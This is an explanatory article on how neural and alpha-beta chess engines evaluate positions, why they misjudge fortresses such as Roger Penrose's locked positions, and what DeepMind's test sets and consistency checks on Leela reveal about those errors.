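# Fortresses and Unusual Puzzles: Where Neural Chess Engines Go Wrong

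## How does a neural chess engine judge a position?

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with a number for how well each side stands. Stockfish, a free engine, usually wins the engine tournaments, and according to its release notes, version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, an engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. Engines built on that method play far better than any person, but they misjudge some positions that a club player understands at a glance. The best-known examples are fortresses, in which the side with fewer pieces avoids losing because the other side cannot break through. They include two locked positions that the mathematician Roger Penrose composed. Engines also misjudge some puzzles whose decisive move looks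 absurd. Understanding these errors requires knowing a few rules of chess and how the engine produces its number.

### The rules that end a game in a draw

A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. Three kinds of draw matter here. Under *Article 5* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, the game ends at once in a draw by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check, however many pieces the opponent has left. Under *Article 9*, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, with the same pieces on the same squares, the same player to move and the same possible moves. A player may also claim a draw when each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.

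Programs track the 50-move rule with a half-move clock, which counts single moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move. At 100, the game can end in a draw. Captures and pawn moves reset the clock because no later move can undo them. Human players have to claim a draw under this rule or by threefold repetition. Draws become automatic for them only after 75 moves by each side or five repetitions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) made both draws automatic at 50 moves and three repetitions when they introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

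These rules end a game in which neither side can make progress, but they can take a long time to do so. If both players move a piece back and forth, the position occurs for the third time after eight half-moves. A player with extra pieces who still hopes to win will avoid repeating the position, and then the game continues until the fifty-move rule ends it, up to 100 half-moves later. A search that looks a few dozen half-moves ahead stops well short of that.

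### Policy and value

No engine can calculate every continuation to the end of the game, because chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Instead, an engine searches some way ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a well-known bishop sacrifice to show why it needs both search and estimation. Before the sacrifice, the two sides have equal material, which is the total value of their pieces (by convention, 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). A player who only looked at the board would give White a slight edge. Playing the moves through leads to positions where White either mates or wins pieces. These are easy to assess, and the engine uses those assessments to judge the original position.

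In AlphaZero a single neural network does the estimating. Silver and colleagues write it as

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its weights. The input holds the current board and the seven before it, along with castling rights, the repetition count and the count of moves without progress. The network therefore has the draw rules' counters in front of it, whether or not training has made good use of them.

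The first output, $p$, is the policy, also called the prior, which gives each legal move a probability before any search. The second output, $v$, is the value, which estimates the game's result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The estimate before search is the raw value, and the estimate after search is the searched value.

The value is an expected result, so a value of 0 can mean either a certain draw or a sharp position that each side would win half the time. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, avoids this ambiguity. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its value output as three separate predictions, for a win, a draw and a loss. Outsiders who want to examine an engine of this type mostly use Leela, because anyone can download it and its networks, while DeepMind has kept AlphaZero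 closed.

### How self-play trains the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. The engine plays both sides, normally from the starting position, and searches before each move. In the 2017 work, each search ran 800 simulations, which the next part explains. To vary the games, Silver and colleagues added noise to the policy at the root of each search. In *Diversifying AI*, a later DeepMind paper, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) also picked each of the first 30 moves at random, favoring those the search had visited more often. After that, the engine played the most visited move.

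When a game ends, training adjusts the weights so as to shrink this quantity, the loss, for positions from the game:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

Here $z$ is the game's result (−1, 0 or +1) and $v$ is the network's value for the position. If the network gave a position +0.9 and the game was drawn, the first term would be 0.81, and lowering $v$ to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.04. In the second term, $\pi$ is the share of the search that each move received and $p$ is the policy. The term multiplies each move's share by the logarithm of its policy probability, adds up the products and flips the sign. It is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$. The 2017 paper adds a third term, $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which penalises large weights.

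The policy learns to predict which moves the search will select, and the value learns to predict game results. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training targets. DeepMind ran this loop over 44 million chess games.

The label $z$ in the loss records how the game ended between two copies of the same engine. If a position is winning but both copies miss the win and the game is drawn, the label is 0. The loss corrects the network only on positions that occur in the training games, so the network's outputs on other positions are extrapolations.

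Leela's volunteers run the same loop on their own computers and had contributed more than 2.5 billion games by June 2025. Generating games takes by far the most computation in this loop, so Monroe and colleagues trained their newer Leela network on stored games from an earlier self-play run.

### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search for short, turns these outputs into a move. It builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root, adding one position per simulation. For every move in the tree, it stores the number of visits $n$, the sum $W$ of the values found beyond that move, the average $Q = W/n$, and the probability $P$ that the policy assigns to it.

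A simulation begins at the root and selects the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

$$U = C \, P \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n}$$

$N$ is the number of visits to the position where the move is being chosen, and $C$ is a factor that grows slowly as the search goes on. $Q$ is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has hardly tried. It drops each time the search visits the move and rises slowly while the search tries other moves. At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest sum of $Q$ and $U$, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

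The search then expands the tree by adding the new position and listing its legal moves, with $n$, $W$ and $Q$ set to zero and $P$ set to the policy's probability for each move. The network also supplies the position's raw value. If the game has ended there, by mate or by one of the draw rules, the search uses the exact score instead of the network's estimate. Finally, the search passes the value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. It flips the value's sign at each level because what is good for White is bad for Black.

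Suppose, with invented numbers, that White has two legal moves, A and B. The policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, $C$ stays at 1.5, and $N$ starts at 1 because the network has already evaluated the root once.

| Simulation | $N$ | $Q+U$ for A | $Q+U$ for B | Move selected | Value returned (for White) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.30 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.42 | A | −0.1 |
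| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | A | −0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.84 | B | +0.4 |

In the fourth row, for instance, A has three visits and an average of −0.1. Its bonus is 1.5 × 0.8 × 2 / 4 = 0.6, so its total is 0.5. B has no visits, so its $Q$ is 0 and its bonus is 1.5 × 0.2 × 2 / 1 = 0.6. B's total is higher, so the search visits B for the first time.

After five simulations, B has the better average, +0.45 against −0.1 for A. But AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, and A has three to B's two, so it would play A if it stopped here. If the averages hold, B will have about four fifths of the visits after a hundred simulations, and AlphaZero would then play B.

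A low policy probability can greatly delay the search's first visit to a move. Suppose B's probability were 0.01 instead of 0.2, and A kept returning +0.3. By the same formula, the search would not visit B until roughly the 580th simulation, out of the 800 that AlphaZero ran for each move in training. Until then the search would have no information about B, however strong the move might be.

### Stockfish and alpha-beta search

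Stockfish comes from an older line of engines that use alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta assumes that each side will pick its best option, so the value of the root is the value of one position at the end of the best line, rather than an average as in tree search. It saves work by pruning. Suppose the engine has found a move for White worth +0.3 and is now examining another. If one Black reply lowers the second move's value to −0.2, the engine can drop that move without looking at Black's other replies, since Black would never choose a reply that is better for White.

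Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second, while the Stockfish of the time searched 70 million. That Stockfish judged positions with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen by hand. AlphaZero won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In August 2020 Stockfish added a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor and quick to update after each move. The network evaluates positions inside the same alpha-beta search. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second.

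Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging suits a large network because the network's errors tend to cancel over many positions, while a search for the best line can carry the largest error to the root. This is plausible, but errors cancel only when some values are too high and others too low. If a network overrates White in every position that the search can reach, the average will be as wrong as the individual values.

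The two families have since grown closer. The Stockfish project trained the network for version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network. Monroe and colleagues write that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest engine and that Leela is often a close second. They measure such gaps in Elo, the chess rating scale. Human ratings range from roughly 500 to 3000, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64 percent.

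### A wrong value and a wrong move

An engine can assign a position a badly wrong value and still choose a good move. Zahavy and colleagues show a Penrose position in which White has only two legal moves, both with the king, and both keep the draw. AlphaZero's raw value predicts a win for White after either move. Someone relying on that value would misunderstand the position but could safely copy the engine's move. An engine picks moves by comparing their values, so an error that raises every value by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

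Trouble starts when one of the options is a certain draw, because the rules score it at exactly 0 and no error can raise that score. Klein describes a 2008 game in which Rybka, an alpha-beta engine from before the neural era, played White against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The position was closed, with the pawns locked, and Rybka had more material. It could have drawn by repetition, but its evaluation put White ahead, so it rated moves that kept the game going above the draw. Eventually Rybka avoided the draw with a bad move, and Nakamura won.

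## What are fortresses and Penrose positions, and why do people see the draw?

A fortress has to keep the stronger side out permanently, and locked pawns like those in Rybka's game against Nakamura are one way to do it.

The simplest fortresses use only a corner of the board. Chess notation letters the files a to h from White's left and numbers the ranks 1 to 8 from White's side. Suppose White has a king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file, and Black has only a king, on a8. White is four points ahead and needs to promote the pawn on a8. But a8 is a light square, and a bishop always stays on the colour it starts on, so White's bishop can never attack it. White's other pieces can't force the king out of the corner either. Black can keep moving the king to a neighbouring square and back. If White takes away all the neighbouring squares, the result is stalemate, which is also a draw.

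Larger fortresses tend to work for the same few reasons. The stronger side's king has no way in, its pawns are usually stuck, and it has no pawn break, meaning a pawn advance that forces lines open. The defender also needs a harmless move on every turn, because chess doesn't allow passing. Without one, the defender could fall into zugzwang, where every available move does damage. In the corner example, the harmless move is the king's step in or out of the corner, and when the king has no legal move left, the game is drawn by stalemate.

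An engine can look up the corner draw in a tablebase, a database that gives the exact result of every position with few pieces. Tablebases don't cover fortresses in which a wall of pawns divides a board still full of pieces. The Penrose positions are extreme examples of these fortresses.

### The position Penrose published in 2017

In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. It is White's turn.

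```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, so the usual count gives Black 33 points to White's 4. Almost all of that material is stuck on the left edge of the board:

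| Black's piece | Why it cannot move |
| --- | --- |
| King a6 | Black's own pieces fill a5, a7, b5 and b6, and White's pawn on c6 guards b7 |
| Queen a5 | Black's own pieces fill all five squares around it |
| Rook a4 | Black's own pieces fill a3, a5 and b4 |
| Rook b5 | Black's own pieces fill a5, b4, b6 and c5 |
| Pawns a7 and b6 | The king on a6 and the rook on b5 stand in front of them |
| Pawns a3, b4 and c5 | White's pawns on a2, b3 and c4 stand in front of them |

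A pawn moves straight ahead but captures diagonally, so Black's pawns could still get out by capturing something. The only squares they attack that Black doesn't already occupy are b2, c3 and d4. All three are dark, and White has nothing on dark squares.

That leaves the bishops, which stand on the dark squares e5, f4 and g3. White's pawns stand on the light squares a2, b3, c4 and c6, so the bishops can never capture them. The bishops also can't give check while White's king stays on light squares.

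White has seven legal moves here. The four king moves, all to light squares (d1, f1, d3 or f3), keep the draw, and the three pawn moves lose.

Two of the losing moves capture a rook, which is tempting for a player 29 points behind. If the b-pawn takes the rook on a4, Black's queen recaptures and is free. If the c-pawn takes the rook on b5, it gives check, but the queen recaptures with check along the diagonal the pawn has opened. The engine Komodo found a forced mate in seven moves after that capture. The remaining pawn move, from c6 to c7, puts the pawn on a dark square, where the bishop on e5 can take it. The pawn also stops guarding b7, so Black's king can walk out and make room for the pieces behind it.

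### A proof that needs no variations

Suppose White does nothing but move the king from e2 to f3 and back. After each of White's moves, three things are true:

1. White's four pawns, and the nine Black pieces and pawns in the table, stand where they started.
2. White's king is on e2 or f3, so everything White owns is on a light square.
3. Black's bishops are on dark squares.

Black's reply can't change any of this, because only the bishops can move and they have nothing to capture. White's king can then return to the square it just left, which is still empty and which no Black piece attacks. So the three statements still hold after White's next move and every later one. Mathematicians call such a property an invariant.

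White's king is never in check, so Black can't give mate. Nobody captures anything or moves a pawn, so the game is drawn when the half-move clock reaches 100, or sooner by repetition. Black can offer a bishop by putting it next to White's king, but White always has another legal move and can decline.

The invariant shows that White cannot lose. The position is a draw if Black can avoid losing too, which is easy. White can win only by promoting the pawn on c6, and one bishop on the diagonal from b8 to h2 prevents this by covering c7. Black also has to keep the bishops off squares where White's king can capture them one at a time.

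The proof doesn't depend on how many bishops Black has, so it also covers the versions with four and seven that Zahavy and colleagues composed. For an engine that explores move by move, though, each extra bishop multiplies the possible continuations. ChessBase (2017), the chess news site, tested this on an old engine, Fritz 13, which identified the draw in seconds with two of the three bishops removed, but not in a reasonable time with only one removed.

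The tree of continuations is enormous, but it contains far fewer distinct positions because the same ones recur by different routes. If White keeps to light squares and leaves the pawns alone, the king has at most 24 squares available. The three bishops share 26 squares, which they can occupy in 2,600 ways. That makes at most 62,400 arrangements, or twice that counting whose turn it is. With a single bishop there would be 624.

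Human players don't go through even the 62,400. In ChessBase India's *Unique case where humans can still trump computers at chess!*, International Master Sagar Shah wrote that he immediately dismissed the two rook captures and the push to c7 because they let Black untangle. That left only the king and the bishops to think about. It was obvious to him that White couldn't lose, but he spent ten minutes looking for the win that the puzzle's publishers had hinted at. He found none unless Black's bishops voluntarily left the key diagonal.

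That is one strong player's report, and most of the evidence that people see this draw quickly consists of similar reports. They are easy to believe for this position because the proof is so short. In other positions, players have been just as confident without a proof and have been wrong. In a 1959 game between Whitaker and Ferriz, White gave up a rook for a knight to reach what looked like a fortress and announced a draw. He argued that a queen can't mate alone and that Black's king and pawn couldn't come to help. He was describing the finished fortress, but the position still had a gap. Tablebases have since shown that Black had a forced win in 19 moves, starting with a queen check that exploits an unprotected rook.

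Composers have built traps around the same mistake. A reader of Friedel's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (2017) posted a 1981 study by Paul Lamford in which the stronger side seems shut in behind a wall of pawns but is supposed to win. Another reader pointed out that a person would probably call both this position and a real fortress drawn, while an engine would call both won, so each would be right about one of them. He suspected that false fortresses are much more common than real ones, which would make the engine right more often. He gave no count, but his argument explains why overrating extra material might do little harm to an engine built to win games.

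### The second Penrose position

Zahavy and colleagues also used another position by Penrose, the one with only two legal moves for White. It turns the colours around:

```
8  k  n  b  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  b  .  p  .  .  .  .
6  p  .  p  P  b  .  .  .
5  P  .  P  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  p  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  P  p
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  P
1  K  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
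```

Each side has five pawns, each blocked by an enemy pawn. Black also has a knight and three bishops, worth 12 points. The bishops are all light-squared this time, and White's pawns all stand on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king back and forth between a1 and b2. Both squares are dark, so the bishops can't attack them, and Black's pawns are too far away to matter.

Black's king has slightly more room than in the 2017 position, because it can step from a8 to a7, but it still can't get out. White's pawns guard b6 and c7, and the knight on b8 can't move because Black's own pawns occupy all three squares it could jump to. Black's bishop on e6 can move freely, but the two bishops beside the king share just four squares with it: a7, a8, b7 and c8. To escape, the king would have to go from a7 through b7 to c8, so both bishops would have to be on other squares. Because they can only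 move on light squares, the only one left for them is a8, which has room for just one.

White's king can also walk along the dark squares and try to capture Black's pawns on g4 and h3. Zahavy and colleagues note that even this wouldn't win the game, because Black could give up the free bishop for one of White's pawns, leaving another fortress.

### The claim and the programmers' reply

The first position became famous in March 2017, when the newly founded Penrose Institute released it through the British newspaper *The Telegraph*. The institute, which wanted to study human consciousness through physics, asked readers to send in their solutions and describe how they had found them. It hoped to scan the brains of people who solved the puzzle fastest or had an interesting moment of insight.

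The institute said the position would defeat a computer while an average player could see the draw. According to its announcement, the three bishops force a search too large for all the computing power on Earth. James Tagg, the institute's director, had given the position to Fritz, which looked 20 moves ahead, made three quarters of a billion calculations and gave the wrong result. Futility Closet, a website of curiosities, quotes Penrose's explanation that a computer "just assumes a black win because of the number of pieces and positions".

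Penrose's puzzle was part of a larger argument. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Penrose has suggested the brain works like a quantum computer and can solve problems that ordinary computers can't. Zahavy and colleagues, who later trained AlphaZero on positions like these, concluded that such positions pose no fundamental or incomputable problem.

Penrose was right about the engines' evaluations. Doggers reports that Stockfish 8 still evaluated White as 28 pawns behind after five minutes. Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 ahead. Black's material lead is worth 29 pawns, so these evaluations roughly matched the material count. AlphaZero's network also misjudges the position, but differently.

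Chess programmers objected to the institute's interpretation of those numbers. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread started by zenpawn on the programming forum TalkChess, Dann Corbit posted the output of three engines that had each analyzed the position for about ten minutes. Depth here is the number of half-moves an engine reports searching ahead.

| Engine | Final choice | Score for White, in pawns | Depth |
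| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not named in the output | King to f3 | −27.98 | 63 |
| Komodo 10 | King to f3 | −33.13 | 53 |
| Houdini 5 | King to f3 | −25.03 | 48 |

All three engines chose a move that draws. The unnamed one preferred taking a rook at depth 1, but from depth 2 on it always chose a king move that draws. Its score hardly changed from depth 17 to the end of the run at depth 63. Corbit, not the engine, took this lack of progress as a sign of a draw.

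The engines chose well because they score a faster loss as worse than being far behind. Komodo gave the king moves an absurd score of about −30, but it scored taking the rook on b5 as a forced mate. It only had to rank the king moves above the capture, and a shallow search was enough for that. Friedel therefore thought Penrose had chosen a poor test. He preferred a 1912 study by W. E. Rudolph in which White can draw only by sacrificing a bishop and engines pick the wrong move.

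H. G. Muller, another programmer in the TalkChess thread, disputed the claim about computing power. He wrote that engines are built to beat other engines, and that an engine's failure on this position only shows that nobody programmed it for the task. A simple check of which piece blocks which would show that only the bishops can ever move. A program could then build a tablebase for three bishops against a king in about a tenth of a second. Muller thought even an Arduino Uno, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, could probably solve the puzzle with suitable software.

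The count of 62,400 arrangements makes Muller's estimate believable, but an ordinary tablebase wouldn't work. Paul Bonham raised this problem in a 2017 thread on another forum, ChessTalk, *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers*. A tablebase position must include both kings, and other pieces lock in Black's king, so those pieces would have to be included as well. Muller's table would have to treat the locked pieces as fixed parts of the board, and the engine would need a way to determine when that was safe.

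Bonham also defended Penrose by saying that playing the position correctly isn't the same as assessing it correctly, and that the puzzle was about assessment. Mathieu Cloutier replied that engines assessed it wrongly simply because the fifty-move limit was too far ahead for their search to reach. When he played the position out with Komodo and Houdini, their scores fell to 0.00 once the limit came within range. If the rule allowed only 15 or 20 moves, he argued, any engine would assess the starting position correctly. His test supports this explanation, but it also supports Bonham's distinction, because the engines recognised the draw only when they could search to the end of the count, whereas the invariant establishes it on the first move.

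Penrose later accepted part of the programmers' case. In a follow-up quoted by Futility Closet, he acknowledged that Fritz and Stockfish had played the position correctly and drawn, but maintained that they don't understand it. Some programs on low skill settings, which played Black and evaluated the position as winning, had avoided repeating the position, lost their bishops one after another and let White's pawn become a queen.

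## How often do engines misjudge such positions?

Tagg's run with Fritz and the forum experiments each dealt with a single position, so they can't show how common the error is. For *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues assembled two sets of positions for scoring engines. The Penrose set has 53 positions and tests the value an engine gives, while the Challenge set has 15 puzzles and tests the moves it plays.

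### How DeepMind built the two sets

More than half of the Penrose set is made up of the two Penrose positions and their variants, most of which add or remove a few pieces. Another 18 are blocked positions that the team composed. In one of these, Black has a king and three pawns on dark squares, while White has a king, three stuck pawns and only light-squared bishops. The set includes this position with one, four and nine bishops, and it's a draw each time. The last six positions are fortresses from the chess literature.

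The table gives the true results for the player to move, counted from the paper's appendix.

| Origin | Positions | Draws | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose's 2017 position and variants | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Penrose position with two legal moves, and variants | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Blocked positions by DeepMind's team | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fortresses from the literature | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
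| Total | 53 | 46 | 5 | 2 |

Most of these positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so the answers rest on short arguments that the paper gives beside each position. Such arguments can be wrong, and the draw Whitaker announced in 1959 also rested on one. One wrong answer among the 53 would change an engine's score by 1.9 percentage points.

Zahavy and colleagues score an engine by letting it search and then comparing its value with the true result, counting a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The engine gets the point if its value is within 0.25 of the true result, regardless of the move it would play. This is lenient because any value from 0.25 to 0.75 passes in a drawn position, which is −0.5 to +0.5 on AlphaZero's own scale. An engine that gives one side an expected score of 70 percent still gets full credit for a draw.

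In the Challenge set, only the engine's moves count. Nine of its puzzles require a draw and six require a win. The set includes Rudolph's bishop sacrifice, which Friedel had recommended as a better test than Penrose's position. The engine has to find a correct move at every step, for each reply the opponent can make. If a puzzle has several solutions, any of them is accepted.

One fortress appears in both sets at different stages. In the Challenge set, White can't stop Black's h3 pawn from becoming a queen, so White has to arrange the remaining pieces to shelter the king on g7. The Penrose set has the position five half-moves later, when Black already has the queen, White's shelter is ready, and the engine only needs to evaluate the position as a draw.

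### The scores after long searches

Zahavy and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, along with Crystal, a Stockfish derivative with added fortress detection. Each had 20 minutes per move on 16 processor threads. AlphaZero ran 100 million simulations per position, the most that memory allowed. DeepMind had retrained AlphaZero for this paper, and the retrained version did as well against Stockfish 8 as the published one.

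The table also includes three larger collections. The Strategic Test Suite tests whether an engine finds the best move in positions that require long-term planning, and gives partial credit for reasonable alternatives. Computer-chess enthusiasts compiled Hard Talkchess from positions that had caused engines trouble over the years. The third collection comes from the puzzle database of Lichess, a free chess website. All scores are percentages.

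| Set | Size | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal 4.1 | AlphaZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose | 53 | 32.2 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Challenge | 15 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| Hard Talkchess | about 200 | 73.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 66.0 |
| Lichess | 560 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 93.7 |
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 97.0 |

The team started with about three million Lichess puzzles, took the 20,000 with the highest difficulty ratings, and kept only those that Stockfish 15 failed to solve in a short search. Every engine still solved about 94 percent or more of them. Stockfish's near-perfect score is less meaningful than it looks because Lichess had used Stockfish to check its solutions. AlphaZero had no such advantage, so its drop from 94 percent on these puzzles to 45 percent on the Penrose set is the fairer comparison.

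Small differences in the top two rows mean very little. Crystal beats Stockfish 15 by a single position on the Penrose set, 31 to 30. On the Challenge set, Stockfish 8 and Crystal differ by one puzzle, which is worth 6.7 points. Stockfish 15 improves on Stockfish 8 more substantially on the Penrose set, by about 13 positions. Stockfish's programmers added a neural network between those versions, but they also changed much else, so the scores can't show which change helped.

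The 53 positions also come from roughly a dozen basic designs, so an engine that handled Penrose's 2017 position well could score many points on its variants.

People chose or composed these positions because they expected engines to fail on them, so a score of 45 percent doesn't show how often AlphaZero goes wrong in games, or even in fortresses generally. It doesn't measure playing strength either. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a version of Leela tuned to start without one of its knights beat Nakamura, then second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz. The scores are also for engines available in 2023, and newer versions of Stockfish have come out since.

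### A program that always answers "draw"

Of the 53 positions in the Penrose set, 46 are draws, so a program that returned 0.5 for every position would score 86.8 percent. Crystal, the best of the four engines, scored 28 percentage points lower.

The engines still misjudged many of the draws. By the lenient standard, AlphaZero got 24 positions right after 100 million simulations. Even if all 24 were draws, it misjudged 22 of the 46 draws. Stockfish 15 misjudged at least 16. These are large errors in positions where, by the paper's analysis, neither side can make progress.

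But a high score on this comparison wouldn't prove that an engine recognises fortresses. Many of the variants change the amount of material but not the result, such as the blocked position with one, four or nine bishops. An engine does well on them if its evaluation stays close to a draw when pieces are added, which it could achieve by treating every locked position as drawn. Such an engine would get nearly full marks here but fail on Lamford's 1981 study, in which the wall of pawns is supposed to have a way through.

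A fairer score would average two percentages, one for the draws and one for the other positions. The program that always answers "draw" would then get 50 percent. But the set has only seven positions that are wins or losses, so each one would change the score by about seven points. A set meant to test whether engines recognize fortresses would need many more pairs of positions that look alike but have different results.

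### Positions that differ by one piece

The Penrose set contains a few such pairs. The clearest come from the Penrose position where White has only two legal moves. In that position, Black has two bishops shut in beside the king, on b7 and c8, and a free one on e6.

| Black's bishops | Black's lead in points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b7, c8 and e6 | 12 | Draw |
| b7 and c8 | 9 | White wins |
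| b7 and e6 | 9 | Black wins |

Without the bishop on e6, White's king can walk across the board, take the pawns on g4 and h3, and make a queen. Without the one on c8, Black's king is no longer trapped, because the other bishop can move to a8 and let it out. Black loses the first position and wins the second with the same material, and does better with 9 extra points than with 12. Any evaluation based on counting pieces would therefore misjudge at least one of the three positions.

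Another pair comes from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. Hazai, playing Black, was losing despite equal material and offered his queen for a knight as a last chance. Petrosian took the queen, which put White six points ahead but let Black seal the pawn wall and draw. The set includes the position before the capture as a win for White and the position after it as a draw.

For many of the variants, Zahavy and colleagues also noted the evaluation of a web version of Stockfish, which they stress was not running at full strength. These notes are separate from the scores above. They are still informative, because they show how the engine's verdict moved when a piece came or went. Here are four variants of Penrose's 2017 position, all of them draws, listed by Black's pieces and pawns outside the locked corner:

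| Outside the corner | Worth | Web Stockfish's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bishop | 3 | Draw |
| Two bishops | 6 | Wrong |
| One bishop and three pawns | 6 | Draw |
| One bishop and four pawns | 7 | Wrong |

ChessBase had seen the same change between one bishop and two with Fritz 13. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines become confused beyond a certain threshold of material. The middle rows don't fit this explanation well, since the extra material is worth the same in both and only one verdict is wrong. The size of the search may explain more. By the counting method used earlier for three bishops, White's king and one bishop have at most 624 arrangements, while the king and two bishops have at most 7,800. A pawn can only advance a few times before it runs out of moves.

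In the position with two legal moves, adding a Black rook on a7 increases Black's lead to 17 points, yet the web version of Stockfish evaluated the new position more easily. The rook cannot move and occupies the only square Black's king could move to. Only the bishop on e6 can still move, so the position is close to stalemate. This also suggests that material alone does not cause the errors, because the extra rook should then have made the evaluation worse.

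Stockfish also misjudged some positions that White can win. In one variant, White has a knight on b6 and wins by advancing the king and collecting Black's pawns. Stockfish evaluated it as a draw, as the always-draw program would. In another, White can force mate in five moves, starting with a quiet pawn move from d5 to d6. Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for Black before the pawn moved and winning for White afterwards.

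### Steingrimsson's study of Leela

In his 2021 study *Chess Fortresses*, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson had already tested the engine Leela by adding and removing pieces. Six of the Challenge set's puzzles come from that study. Changing one piece at a time is a good way to find out what an engine's evaluation depends on. If an engine recognises a fortress, its evaluation should change when a piece that holds the fortress together is removed, but not when an irrelevant one is.

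Steingrimsson ran several of Leela's networks on a collection of fortresses and their altered versions. Zahavy and colleagues report that even the best network failed to solve all of them after a million simulations. In many of the failures, the search hadn't explored the correct move enough to show that it worked. In others, Leela found the correct move but still misjudged the position, much as AlphaZero did in the Penrose position where both legal moves draw.

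He got better results when he considered several of Leela's top-ranked moves instead of only the first, and when he led the engine through the stages of a solution. This supports the explanation that the search had neglected the right move, because leading Leela to the later positions shouldn't have helped if it couldn't evaluate them correctly. But both methods need outside help. A longer list is more likely to contain the right move, but someone has to recognise it, and leading the engine through a solution requires already knowing the solution.

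Steingrimsson concluded that Leela generalises poorly to puzzle positions and that more exploration helps. He also suggested training engines with different skills, as DeepMind later did with AlphaZero.

### Contradictions in ordinary positions

Estimating how often an engine goes wrong in general requires positions that nobody picked for their difficulty. No one knows the true value of most such positions, because the engine is stronger than any person who could check it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) got around this by comparing pairs of positions that must have the same value. If an engine gives the two positions very different values, at least one value is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

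They used four checks on Leela:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
- If there are no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference, because all the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction.
- If White and Black swap positions, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- If the engine's recommended move really is the best one, the value should stay about the same after it.

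For the rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions in which each side had the same four pieces and no pawns. Such positions are rare in master games. The other checks used 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database that includes master games. Leela ran 400 simulations per evaluation, far fewer than in the studies above, and gave values from −1 to +1. The table shows how often the paired values differed by more than a given amount.

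| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 | More than 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Serious contradictions were rare, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 random positions (0.09 percent), but some would matter in play. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning. The move allowed White to force mate, and Leela's estimate for Black fell to zero once it was played.

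The rate is highest for rotations and reflections, possibly because the positions were unusual and because Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference across seven transformations of each one, which gave them more chances to find a contradiction. They found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced the random positions with ones generated by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest contradictions. Giving Leela eight times as many simulations reduced the failures by a factor of only three to about seven.

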